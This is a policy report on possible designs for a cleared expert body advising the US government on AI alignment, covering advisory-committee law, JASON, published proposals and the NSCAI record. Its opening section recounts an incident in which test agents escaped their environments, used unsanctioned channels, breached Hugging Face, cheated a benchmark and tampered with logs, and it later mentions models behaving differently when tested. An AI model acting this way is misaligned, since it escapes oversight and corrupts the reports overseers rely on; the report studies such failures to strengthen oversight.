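# Proposed designs for a cleared advisory body on AI alignment and national security

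## What a cleared advisory body is, and why AI alignment raises the question

A cleared advisory body is a group of experts, mostly from outside government, who hold security clearances and advise officials on subjects that involve secret information. The United States has relied on such groups since the early Cold War, mainly for advice on nuclear weapons, missiles and intelligence. Under proposals for a cleared body on AI alignment, independent experts would tell the government whether advanced AI systems do what their makers intend and stay under human control.

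### What such a body can and cannot do

An advisory body can study a question, recommend a course of action and warn officials about a danger, but it cannot license a model, fine a developer or order anyone to switch a system off. This limit comes from the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, which restricts advisory committees "solely" to advisory functions, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, and leaves every decision on their advice to the President or another federal officer.

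An advisory committee cannot require any federal action in response to its reports, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service overview (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). But after a committee that advises the President makes a public report, the President must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Committees that advise an agency have no such guarantee, and their warnings are less useful if the agency doesn't have to reply.

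### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers and operators intend. The term also refers to research on how to achieve this. A misaligned system may be highly capable and skillfully pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control. For example, if a misaligned chatbot has no access to other computers, its operator can turn it off.

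An incident in July 2026 shows why governments now ask about both. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models, with reduced safeguards, when the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, the models' actions were at odds with the tasks it had set them. They passed messages over channels they had no permission to use, exploited security flaws in shared infrastructure, and got onto the internet and from there into other organizations' systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what outside investigators found. About 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), each in a separate test environment, shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the test they were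 taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and some attempts involved tampering with logs. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

A United Nations panel of 40 independent scientists took up the incident in September. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. He said all three had occurred together in a real system over the summer. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the panel did not forecast a large-scale loss of control, but also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.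 That caution seems right, since the behavior of models with reduced safeguards is weak evidence of how the same models behave in ordinary use. President Trump has since named the Director of National Intelligence to lead a Super Intelligence Force on AI, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported, but a task force under a serving official differs from a panel of independent experts.

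### Clearances, and whether alignment advice needs them

A security clearance is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels of classification by the harm that disclosure could cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Besides a clearance at the right level, a person must have a need to know, meaning that whoever controls the information has decided that the person requires it for a particular piece of work.

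Compartments add another barrier. Controls on sensitive compartmented information protect intelligence sources and methods, special access programs protect certain weapons and operations, and each compartment has its own access list. (The Energy Department runs a parallel system for nuclear-weapon data.) A panel whose members all hold Top Secret clearances might therefore be unable to read an intelligence report on foreign AI if the agency that owns it keeps them off the list.

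Military use is the clearest reason why advisers on alignment might need security clearances. If the armed forces use a model for planning or targeting, the tasks, the data and the failures are likely to be secret, and an outside expert cannot judge whether the model follows its operators' intentions without seeing them. Intelligence agencies may also have information about foreign models that is not public, such as whether a laboratory abroad has had control failures. Test results can be sensitive too, because a full record of how a model broke into a network is partly a set of instructions for doing it again.

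The companies, however, hold much of the most telling material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says independent investigators of an incident would have to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning evolved, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether copies of the model colluded. They would also have to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's report that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Training records and internal logs are usually trade secrets rather than government secrets, so even an adviser with the highest security clearance needs the developer's consent, a contract or a statute to see them.

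There is a serious case that the body needs no clearances. Most alignment research is public. Researchers publish their methods and run many of their experiments on models that anyone can obtain, and the central problem, how to train a system that pursues the goals its makers intend, is not secret. The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident lends this view some support. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in the full report behind Greenblatt's summary, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The report, published in August, states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. The public thus got a detailed account of a grave control failure without a government panel. But the investigators worked with OpenAI's permission, and the company took part in the redactions.

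Clearances also have drawbacks. With narrow exceptions, the government grants them only to US citizens, which excludes much of an international research field. They also bring prepublication review, in which the government checks what cleared people write before they publish it. On balance, the argument for clearances is strong for military and intelligence questions but weak for others. A body could reasonably clear some of its members and do much of its work in the open.

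### JASON, the usual model

People who call for a cleared scientific panel most often have JASON in mind. The group dates from 1960, when Sputnik led a new generation of scientists to advise on defense, as physicists had during the Second World War. SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in an archival database, describes 30 to 40 scientists, largely university professors, who work each summer in La Jolla, California, on questions from government agencies. The members hold clearances, so a study's sponsor, the agency that commissions it and usually pays for it, can show them secret programs. Their work has led to usable technology, including a laser that helps correct for atmospheric distortion and that the Air Force uses to photograph passing spy satellites, according to WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. JASON also insists on selecting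 its own members, unlike many government panels, as the Federation of American Scientists (2020) noted. At the time, the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit contractor, gave the group administrative support, and Congress was about to authorize $3 million for its overhead.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Most outside advice to the executive branch comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. Congress passed it out of concern that advisory groups had multiplied and that their work was neither consistent nor transparent. The Act covers groups that the President or an agency establishes or uses for advice and that include at least one member who is not a federal employee. A panel of outside alignment experts would normally meet that description. Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 committees under the Act in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58 percent of them, and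 presidential directives required 3 percent.

The General Services Administration rewrote the detailed rules in *Federal Management Regulation* (2025), a final rule of December 16, 2025. The current text is in *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

An agency that wants to create an advisory committee on its own authority must first consult the General Services Administration and explain in writing why the committee is essential, what it will cost and why no other source can supply the advice. It must then publish a notice at least seven days before it files the committee's charter. These steps are not required for a committee that Congress or the President requires. Every charter states the committee's objectives and duties, the official who receives its advice, its estimated yearly cost and the expected number of meetings.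 The committee may not meet until the agency has filed the charter. It lapses after two years unless a statute gives it a different term or the President or the agency renews it.

Membership must be fairly balanced in points of view and in the functions the committee performs. This balance is hard to achieve for alignment because many of the people with first-hand knowledge of frontier models work for the companies that build them. An agency can appoint such a person as a special government employee, who must file a financial disclosure and follow conflict-of-interest rules. It can also appoint a representative of an industry or another group. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that agencies do not review representatives for conflicts of interest, because they are expected to speak for a particular side.

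Meetings are open to the public by default, with notice in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead (earlier rules required fifteen). A designated federal officer must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it when he or she thinks the public interest requires doing so. The officer also approves the agenda, except for presidential committees.

To close a meeting, the head of the agency must issue a written determination that cites one of the ten grounds in the Government in the Sunshine Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 94-409*, 1976). Two of these grounds fit an alignment body closely: properly classified matters of defense or foreign policy, and trade secrets or confidential commercial information. A cleared body could therefore do its sensitive work in closed meetings and remain under FACA. The public would learn that a meeting was taking place and, in outline,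 what it concerned, unless the President withheld notice for reasons of national security. The committee would have to keep detailed minutes of the closed session and issue a summary of its activities at least once a year. The notice and open-meeting rules do not apply to sessions in which members gather facts without deliberating.

A committee's minutes, drafts, working papers and studies must be available for public inspection, and the agency may not require people to file a Freedom of Information Act request to see them. The agency can still withhold information that the Act exempts from disclosure, including classified information. Committee reports go to the Library of Congress, subject to the same exemptions.

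FACA's requirements do not apply to several kinds of committee. A committee made up wholly of federal employees is outside the Act, but it cannot include outsiders. The U.S. Code also exempts committees that the Central Intelligence Agency establishes or uses. Since a 2010 amendment, it has exempted those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as well, if the director determines that a committee cannot comply for reasons of national security. The existence of an exempt committee can still become public. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Intelligence Advisory Committees Identified* describes a 2013 report to Congress in which ODNI named seven outside advisory committees. But the public had to wait for that report, whereas FACA would have required a charter before a committee's first meeting. The regulations also exclude committees that a non-federal organization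 creates and the executive branch does not manage or control, which may allow a panel at a university or a nonprofit to operate outside FACA. Committees of the National Academies, the private bodies that advise the government on science, are subject only to a separate section of the Act.

### Four tests for any design

The value of a cleared alignment body, wherever it might sit, depends first on what its members could see. That depends on their level of clearance, whether agencies would admit them to the relevant compartments, and whether developers would show them models, logs and training records.

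The next test is who chooses the body's questions. JASON works on questions from agencies, and under FACA a federal officer approves the agenda of every advisory committee except presidential ones. An agency might prefer not to ask about an AI program that could embarrass it. Self-tasking, the authority to start a study without a sponsor's request, would remove that obstacle but would not by itself provide access or money.

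An advisory body's independence also depends on who can dismiss its members or cut its funding. FACA requires agency heads to protect a committee's advice from inappropriate influence by the official who appoints its members, but under the regulations that official can dismiss members at will unless a statute or directive provides otherwise. *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the removal of all members of Pentagon advisory boards whom neither the President nor Congress had appointed, with individual exceptions possible. A group that chooses its own members can still lose its funding. In 2019 the Pentagon dropped its plans for a new JASON contract two days before the old one expired and offered to pay for a single study instead, according to an official cited in the Federation of American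 Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The old contract had also let other agencies commission studies. Congress later directed the department to reach a new arrangement with the group, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

The last issue is what reaches the public. A body can put secret material in a classified annex, a separate part of a report, so that the main text can be published. Without an arrangement like this, the public can wait a long time. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes how, in 1967, war games suggesting that nuclear weapons might help in Vietnam alarmed JASON's members. Their secret study of the question stayed classified until 2002.

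The evidence on these tests is uneven. A written proposal shows what its authors want and how precisely they have planned it, but not whether the body would work. The record of a finished commission or a working institute shows what one group managed with its particular leaders and budget, but it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the design. Statutes and charters establish who holds which formal powers, but officials may never use them. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of designs. With so few bodies to compare, each set up for a different purpose, the choice between seats has to rest on analogy and a close reading of the rules.

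## What the written proposals ask for

Most of the published plans that come closest to a cleared advisory body propose a larger government office, with its own staff, that would test AI models and warn the President about dangerous ones. In these plans, outside experts are more often recruits, reviewers or interview subjects than independent advisers. The plans are still relevant to the four tests because they set out who would see secret material, who would raise an alarm and who would pay.

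### Where the authors would put it

Two of the plans would place the new body at the Commerce Department. The more detailed is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo by a fellow in a part-time policy program. It proposes enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The enlarged center, "CAISI+", would have 80 to 150 technical staff and separate directorates for model evaluation, emergency response and research. Based on the memo's mid-2025 figures, it would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. CAISI's budget at the time was $10 million.

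The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the President, had proposed a different structure in October 2023. Its *Recommendations* (2023) called for an AI Lead Rapid Response Team to catalog incidents, test models and coordinate the response to AI threats. Commerce would lead a group of sponsoring agencies, with support from others such as Defense or Energy. The team would work inside a federally funded research and development center, an institute that an outside organization runs for the government under a long-term contract. NAIAC preferred this arrangement because companies could share proprietary information there and because several existing centers had suitable staff.

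Commerce has a practical claim to the job. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan involve the department, but warns that it will face immense institutional challenges in carrying them out.

The State Department commissioned a broader plan from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote the plan, *Defense in Depth*, for the department's review but said the views were their own. VentureBeat describes their first step as an "AI observatory", a government center that would assess AI threats and share information about them. Working groups drawn from several agencies would prepare for incidents. The plan's sequence, as quoted in Claims Journal (2024), begins with interim safeguards, followed by basic oversight,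 a new regulatory agency and finally international rules.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) made 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an August report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They were responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. One of the report's seven areas is state capacity, meaning the government's ability to understand and respond to AI systems that do AI research. The final recommendation is that countries with national AI institutes work together on risk guidelines and on the technical means to verify agreements.

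Two academic papers depart further from the usual advisory committee. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, but takes no position on whether it should. She would place a civilian-led board of technical experts inside that project, and Congress would give the board power to approve or block the largest training runs. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) call for an international monitoring group that is independent of any one government and of the AI companies. The group would search open sources, such as public records and transcripts that users share online, for signs of loss of control.

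*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists steps the government could take now, including forming a cross-agency team to assess models and a White House-led organization to develop strategy. In Congress, a Senate bill proposed an AGI steering committee at the Defense Department, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put a testing program at the Energy Department.

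### People and access

The staff of CAISI+ would be federal employees. The memo calls for special hiring powers and higher pay to attract leading American researchers, and would assign 40 to 60 percent of the staff to technical research, including alignment. NAIAC's only requirement for the composition of its response team was deep technical skill and knowledge of how people use AI in practice.

Both Commerce plans imply that many staff would hold clearances, but neither addresses need to know or compartments. NAIAC wanted the team to "combine open, restricted, and classified work" and to cover both military and civilian networks. The Federation of American Scientists memo is more specific about equipment. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and others use secret data on nuclear weapons design. The author therefore calls for a computing facility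 that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by a foreign government. It could be fairly small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in xAI's Colossus cluster. Until it opened, CAISI+ would seek time on classified computers at Energy Department laboratories. Without such a facility, CAISI+ could not safely hold the models, and the government would learn much less from its tests.

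The plan gives CAISI+ much weaker access to companies than to secrets. The center would depend on voluntary agreements, so a developer could refuse to cooperate even in the case that most worried the government. The author asks the White House only to study whether the center needs subpoena power, incident reports or a legal right to examine models.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If the bill passes, an advisory body at Commerce would start with material that a body housed elsewhere would have to request.

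Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the broadest access. Her board would have the same access to data centers, information and personnel as contractors who work on site. She models its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

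That last safeguard would be harder to copy for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk research, so a distinguished publication record would not be enough. She suggests recruiting from CAISI and from independent research groups such as METR. But METR has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, as she notes elsewhere, so a board with such members would need rules on conflicts of interest.

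Bollinger and colleagues propose a monitoring group that would have no clearances and no power to demand data. It would accept contributions from governments, universities, civil society and individual analysts, but would lack access to much of the best evidence. They identify 12 kinds of observable trace, from public code repositories to network traffic, but acknowledge that the most revealing records are often in company logs. For that material, the group would rely on intermediaries such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which already tests models before release.

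### Who would raise the alarm

The director of CAISI+ would by statute be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy across the government. The director could submit threat assessments for the President's daily intelligence briefing, contact the national security adviser directly, call emergency sessions of the NSC's senior committees, and issue formal warnings through the channels used for terrorism.

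These powers would let the director raise a danger that no other official had asked about. They are the closest either Commerce plan comes to self-tasking, but they apply to severe or imminent threats, and early signs of misalignment may not appear to be either. For instance, if a model were found to behave differently when it detects a test, it might take months of study to determine how serious the finding was, and the emergency channel would be a poor fit. The center would have a research arm for such work, although the memo doesn't specify who would decide what it studied.

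*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposes a simpler version of the same idea, an office that would forecast dangerous capabilities, keep in regular contact with AI companies and alert the President in an emergency. The government could also place auditors inside the companies and train hotline staff to recognize an AI emergency.

Hastings-Woodhouse focuses more on lower-level staff, since the engineers who work with a model are likely to see problems first. She proposes a dissent channel that would require managers to resolve safety concerns, not just note them. Her main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command. On the AGI project, a representative could speak for the employee to preserve anonymity, and the employee could appeal the result. A cleared advisory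 body could use a similar channel to learn of problems that its sponsor would rather not raise.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who estimate risk from those who manage it. A 1983 National Research Council report recommended a clear conceptual distinction between the two jobs, but it did not recommend separate staffs, because that might hinder communication. She thinks the stakes of AGI justify separate staffs. Managers who fear losing a race with China may be tempted to accept a low estimate of the danger. Her argument is one of the better reasons for an outside panel, though she makes it for a team within the project.

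### Money and dismissal

The CAISI+ memo sets no term of office for the director and no protection against dismissal, so a director who can reach the national security adviser at any hour may still be easy to remove. The memo does more to secure the budget, with a five-year authorization and a preference for multi-year funding under its own line in the appropriation. After three years, the Government Accountability Office would review the center's effectiveness and the National Academies would study its scientific rigor, but these independent experts would not direct the center's work.

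NAIAC proposed a cheaper option, a team that would use existing legal authority and, as far as possible, existing funds from several agencies. Shared sponsorship could make the team less dependent on any one official, but it would also give several agencies a say in its work.

Bollinger and colleagues reject direct funding from a single government and propose relying mainly on philanthropy, with a budget of about $50 million for the first two to three years. They acknowledge that foundations answer to no electorate, that their priorities shift, and that most of the money for AI safety comes from the United States and Britain. They would limit the share that any single funder or region could provide, and would require written agreements before the group accepted computing power or model access from a company. These safeguards are more thorough than those in either Commerce plan, perhaps because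 the group would have no legal powers and little to offer besides its independence.

### Publication

The plans include few details about what the public could read. CAISI+ would report to Congress each year on its performance and on AI risks, but the memo has no rule for releasing test results or preparing an unclassified version. NAIAC expected its team to circulate alerts and best practices, but also left out any procedure for secret findings.

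Hastings-Woodhouse raises the Defense Department's inspector general as a possible source of oversight for the AGI project. The inspector general's reports are a useful precedent. They go to Congress twice a year, and a public version must follow within 60 days, without material that could threaten national security. She sets no publication deadline for the board's own decisions.

Bollinger and colleagues would publish their general methods but restrict the detailed signs they use to detect a rogue system, because a capable AI system could read about those signs and learn to avoid detection. A cleared body would also have this reason for secrecy, which is separate from protecting state secrets. Fist and colleagues generally prefer that companies disclose information about automated research publicly, but would reserve some particularly sensitive details for the government.

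### How far the evidence goes

None of these plans is based on a trial of the body it describes. The CAISI+ memo bases its argument on cases and comparable budgets, including about $125 million in initial funding for UK AISI. This evidence is enough to show that the cost is within the normal range for a national technology program, but not that a President would act on the director's warnings.

NAIAC's main example is the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA established in the 1980s at an existing research center. The team had basic capabilities within several months. This is fair evidence that a response team can start quickly at an existing institution. It is weaker evidence that such a team could judge alignment, because researchers have no agreed test of what goal a model is pursuing, whereas engineers can often confirm a software flaw by reproducing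 it.

NAIAC later acknowledged in its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), which drew on two expert panels held that March, that alignment had proved hard to measure, and it called the evidence for catastrophic risk "largely speculative" for the time being. It recommended more research and a broad definition of AI safety, but no new body. The Hugging Face incident has since provided evidence of a real control failure, though not of a catastrophe, so that judgment needs updating. The committee's members in May 2024 included academics and civil society leaders, but also a co-founder of Anthropic and executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia.

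Harris and colleagues consulted most widely, speaking with more than 200 people in AI laboratories, cybersecurity and government, according to VentureBeat. These conversations can show which dangers insiders worry about, but they aren't equivalent to a survey because the participants weren't chosen at random. Their firm also had an interest in the answer, since its founders set it up to give the government independent advice on AI risk.

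The two academic papers used expert interviews, which are good for finding weak points in a design but poor for predicting how it will perform. Hastings-Woodhouse does not report how many people she interviewed, and she bases much of her case on precedents such as CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence messages. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This shows that a message can be delivered quickly, but it doesn't show that the recipients will make a good decision.

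Bollinger and colleagues combined a literature review with 14 interviews. They say nobody had tested their detection methods against a real loss of control, since none had been confirmed. Their paper appeared on June 23, 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That break-in could now serve as a first test case.

### What the plans leave open

The table compares the five plans that center on a new or enlarged body. It omits the Institute for Progress report, which is a package of measures for companies, Congress and foreign governments.

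| Plan | Seat | Members | Secret material | Source of questions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Commerce, through CAISI | Federal staff | Secure computers; voluntary access to companies | Broad mandate; director may issue warnings | Yearly report to Congress; no rule on findings |
| NAIAC | Research center under Commerce-led sponsorship | Technical staff; no selection rule | Open, restricted and classified work | Six core activities for several sponsors | Alerts and best practices; no rule on secret findings |
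| Harris and colleagues | Federal "AI observatory" | No rule in VentureBeat's account | Threat analysis within government | Threat evaluation and warning signs | No rule in VentureBeat's account |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Inside a government AGI project | Civilian-led board of technical experts | Same access as on-site contractors | Set checkpoints, staff alarms and dissent | Inspector general's reports as a precedent |
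| Bollinger and colleagues | International, outside security agencies | Analysts from many institutions | None; open sources and voluntary sharing | The group's own monitoring | Open methods; restricted detection details |

The proposals agree that the government, or the world, needs better warning of dangerous AI, and that company reports alone will not provide it. They disagree about how much power an advisory body should have. Hastings-Woodhouse would let experts stop a training run, Harris and colleagues would build toward a regulator, and Bollinger and colleagues want monitoring without enforcement. They also disagree about how close the body should be to the state, since closer ties give it access to secrets but expose it to pressure from the officials it advises.

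No plan in the table meets all four tests, at least judging by its own text or VentureBeat's account. The Commerce plans are strongest on classified work but include little about dismissal or publication. Bollinger and colleagues protect independence but give up privileged access. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to a complete design, but her board would make binding decisions for a project that does not exist, and she does not say what would protect its members from removal.

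The proposals also don't cite JASON as a model. The CAISI+ memo builds on an existing office, NAIAC on a computer emergency team and Hastings-Woodhouse on nuclear regulators, while Bollinger and colleagues cite METR and the open-source work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Someone may have proposed a JASON for AI elsewhere, but the idea has had little influence on these plans. JASON's independence may be one reason. According to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), about one of the physicists who founded the group, that independence was part of the founders' vision and later caused friction with JASON's government sponsors. An author who wants an agency to adopt a plan may prefer a body that the agency can manage.

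### Duplication and delay

A skeptical official could reasonably ask why the government needs another source of advice when it already has CAISI, the new Super Intelligence Force and about a thousand advisory committees. A further round of expert review could also delay decisions in a field where new models appear every few weeks.

NAIAC anticipated the complaint that its proposed team would duplicate existing work. The team would handle only risks unique to AI, leave ordinary cybersecurity to the offices that already handle it, and draw on existing centers and money. The CAISI+ memo likewise proposes expanding an existing office, and argues that the real problem is a lack of capacity, since CAISI's budget was roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. These points answer the complaint well for a staffed office, but less well for a panel of outsiders, which would have to justify itself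 as a check on such offices.

Two other groups argue that existing offices are falling short. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls the government "structurally unable" to meet its needs in AI, because federal pay is capped at around $250,000, hiring is slow and CAISI is not authorized by statute. Part-time advisers could keep their other jobs, which would avoid the pay problem. The Institute for Progress points out that after Anthropic released its Mythos model, the White House hurriedly formed a task force and the agency that defends critical infrastructure went weeks without access to the model. This episode supports the case for earlier warning, but it also suggests that a new panel would be of little use if it had to wait as long for access.

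The proposers disagree about how much delay to accept. Fist and colleagues want any measure to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts delay, arguing that the project should wait if engineers cannot show that a more powerful system is safe. An advisory body would cause less delay, because officials could go ahead without its report. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an intermediate model. The Energy Department must give it access to nuclear facilities and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. An alignment panel with those two rights could obtain evidence and an official answer, but could not stop anything.

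## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 to 2021

In August 2018, the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a large inquiry that ran until October 2021. It covered far more than alignment, but its members came mostly from outside government, received classified briefings and advised both the President and Congress. Its record is therefore a useful check on the proposed designs.

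### The founding statute

Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, set up "an independent Commission" in the executive branch, outside any department, to review advances in AI and related technologies. Congress asked the commission to consider how to "advance the development" of AI to meet the country's security and defense needs. It also listed topics for the review, which NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report repeats. Most concern competitiveness, investment, workforce and data, but the list includes the risks of military use, ethics and the future evolution of AI.

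Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce each appointed some of the 15 members, according to Levine (2020) in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Members served for the life of the commission. No single official controlled the membership, and even an order as broad as Hegseth's in 2025 would not have removed the members Congress appointed.

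The commission was less independent in its daily work. *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission* (Edwards, 2018) reports a first-year budget of $10 million from the defense act. The Defense Department helped with personnel, office space and contracting so that work could start quickly, according to a government text reproduced by LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people. In NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Ylli Bajraktari thanks agencies for lending civilian and military staff. Borrowed staff know how their agency works, but they expect to return to it, which could make them reluctant to criticize it.

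The original timetable was unrealistic. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* lists a first report due by February 2019, annual reports due in August 2019 and August 2020, and an end date of October 2020. The commissioners did not start work until the spring of 2019. They delivered an initial report that July and an interim report in November. Congress later gave them another year, with a final report due on March 1, 2021.

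### How the commission worked

Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. All the members had other jobs. The full commission met every other month and its working groups met monthly, according to *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. By September 2019, members had received more than 100 briefings from agencies and members of Congress.

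These briefings were voluntary. The court found no sign that the commission could subpoena witnesses, and contrasted the commission with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can compel testimony, demand documents and require reports from the energy secretary. Voluntary briefings were probably enough for a review of national strategy, since agencies had reason to explain their programs to people who might recommend more money for them. An alignment panel would more often ask for records that make their owner look bad, such as a developer's logs after an incident, so it could not count on the same cooperation.

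The commissioners decided early to issue recommendations throughout their work, citing the federal budget calendar and the pace of AI development. They released the first set in March 2020 and planned to add more each quarter. They also wrote a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic, which Congress could not have had in mind in 2018. This is modest evidence that a broad mandate lets a commission take up new questions without a new request, although help with a pandemic was unlikely to draw objections.

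The final report followed the same practical approach. The commissioners released NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) in January and unanimously approved the finished version before submitting it on March 1, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The finished report has 16 chapters, "blueprints" that set out steps for each department, and draft bills and executive orders. The commissioners say they withheld classified material. Their public list of publications includes no classified annex, but one could exist unlisted.

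### Which recommendations became policy

Lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, its former spokesperson Tara Rigler told The Batch in *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. These recommendations included testing recruits for computational thinking, funding AI research outside defense and training personnel offices to recruit AI specialists. Rigler also credited the commission with prompting the State Department to form a cyberspace bureau.

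The count of 19 measures comes from the commission's own side, and it can't be used to calculate an adoption rate without the total number of recommendations. Congress passed the act before the commission published its main product, the final report. The 19 measures therefore came from the interim recommendations, and the count doesn't cover what happened to the final ones.

For a rough comparison, the Washington think tank FDD (2020) reports that the government has historically adopted in full about 31 percent of the recommendations of commissions that did not follow a disaster. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 act as NSCAI, was about to get 25 of its 52 legislative recommendations, or 48 percent, into the 2021 act. NSCAI may have done as well, but Rigler's figure is not enough to establish this.

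It is clearer how the commission's recommendations were adopted than what share of them were. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, the chair welcomed four commissioners from a body "created by this committee". The armed services committees draft a defense authorization act every year, so they were receptive to proposals, and the commission gave them text ready to insert in the bill. During debate on the 2021 act, a House member credited several provisions to a "defense policy board" under Schmidt and Work, misnaming the commission (Congressional Record, 2020). After the final report, commissioners planned to spend six months on implementation and to aim for the next defense act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

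The commission's larger requests were less successful. It wanted a new White House body to write a strategy for technological competitiveness and a digital service academy to train technologists for government, but neither existed when the commission closed. In Washington, a small change to an existing program is usually easier to pass than a new institution.

The 19 successes are limited evidence of how an alignment panel would fare. The ones that The Batch describes gave agencies more money, staff or skills. An alignment panel would sometimes have to advise delaying a system that an agency wanted, and none of those examples shows how Congress would treat such advice.

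### Reliability, testing and alignment

The seventh chapter of the final report comes closest to addressing alignment. It covers robust and reliable AI, cooperation between people and machines, testing, leadership, and accountability. NSCAI's published summary of the chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, argues that if AI systems often fail to work as designed, or are unpredictable in harmful ways, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. On this view, safety matters largely because the armed forces need to trust AI systems before they will use them. Commissioner Steve Chien called justified confidence "the critical issue" for widespread deployment, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI*.

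The commissioners wrote that the methods used for older systems were inefficient at showing whether AI would "perform as intended when interacting with humans and other systems", and that the government would need an entirely new type of testing. A National Academies panel quoted this passage in *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023).

The commission was mainly concerned with reliability, although "perform as intended" is close to a definition of alignment. An unreliable system fails at its task, for example by mistaking a bus for a tank. Repeated trials can measure how often that happens, but they are a poor way to find a capable system with the wrong goal, particularly one that can detect that it is being tested.

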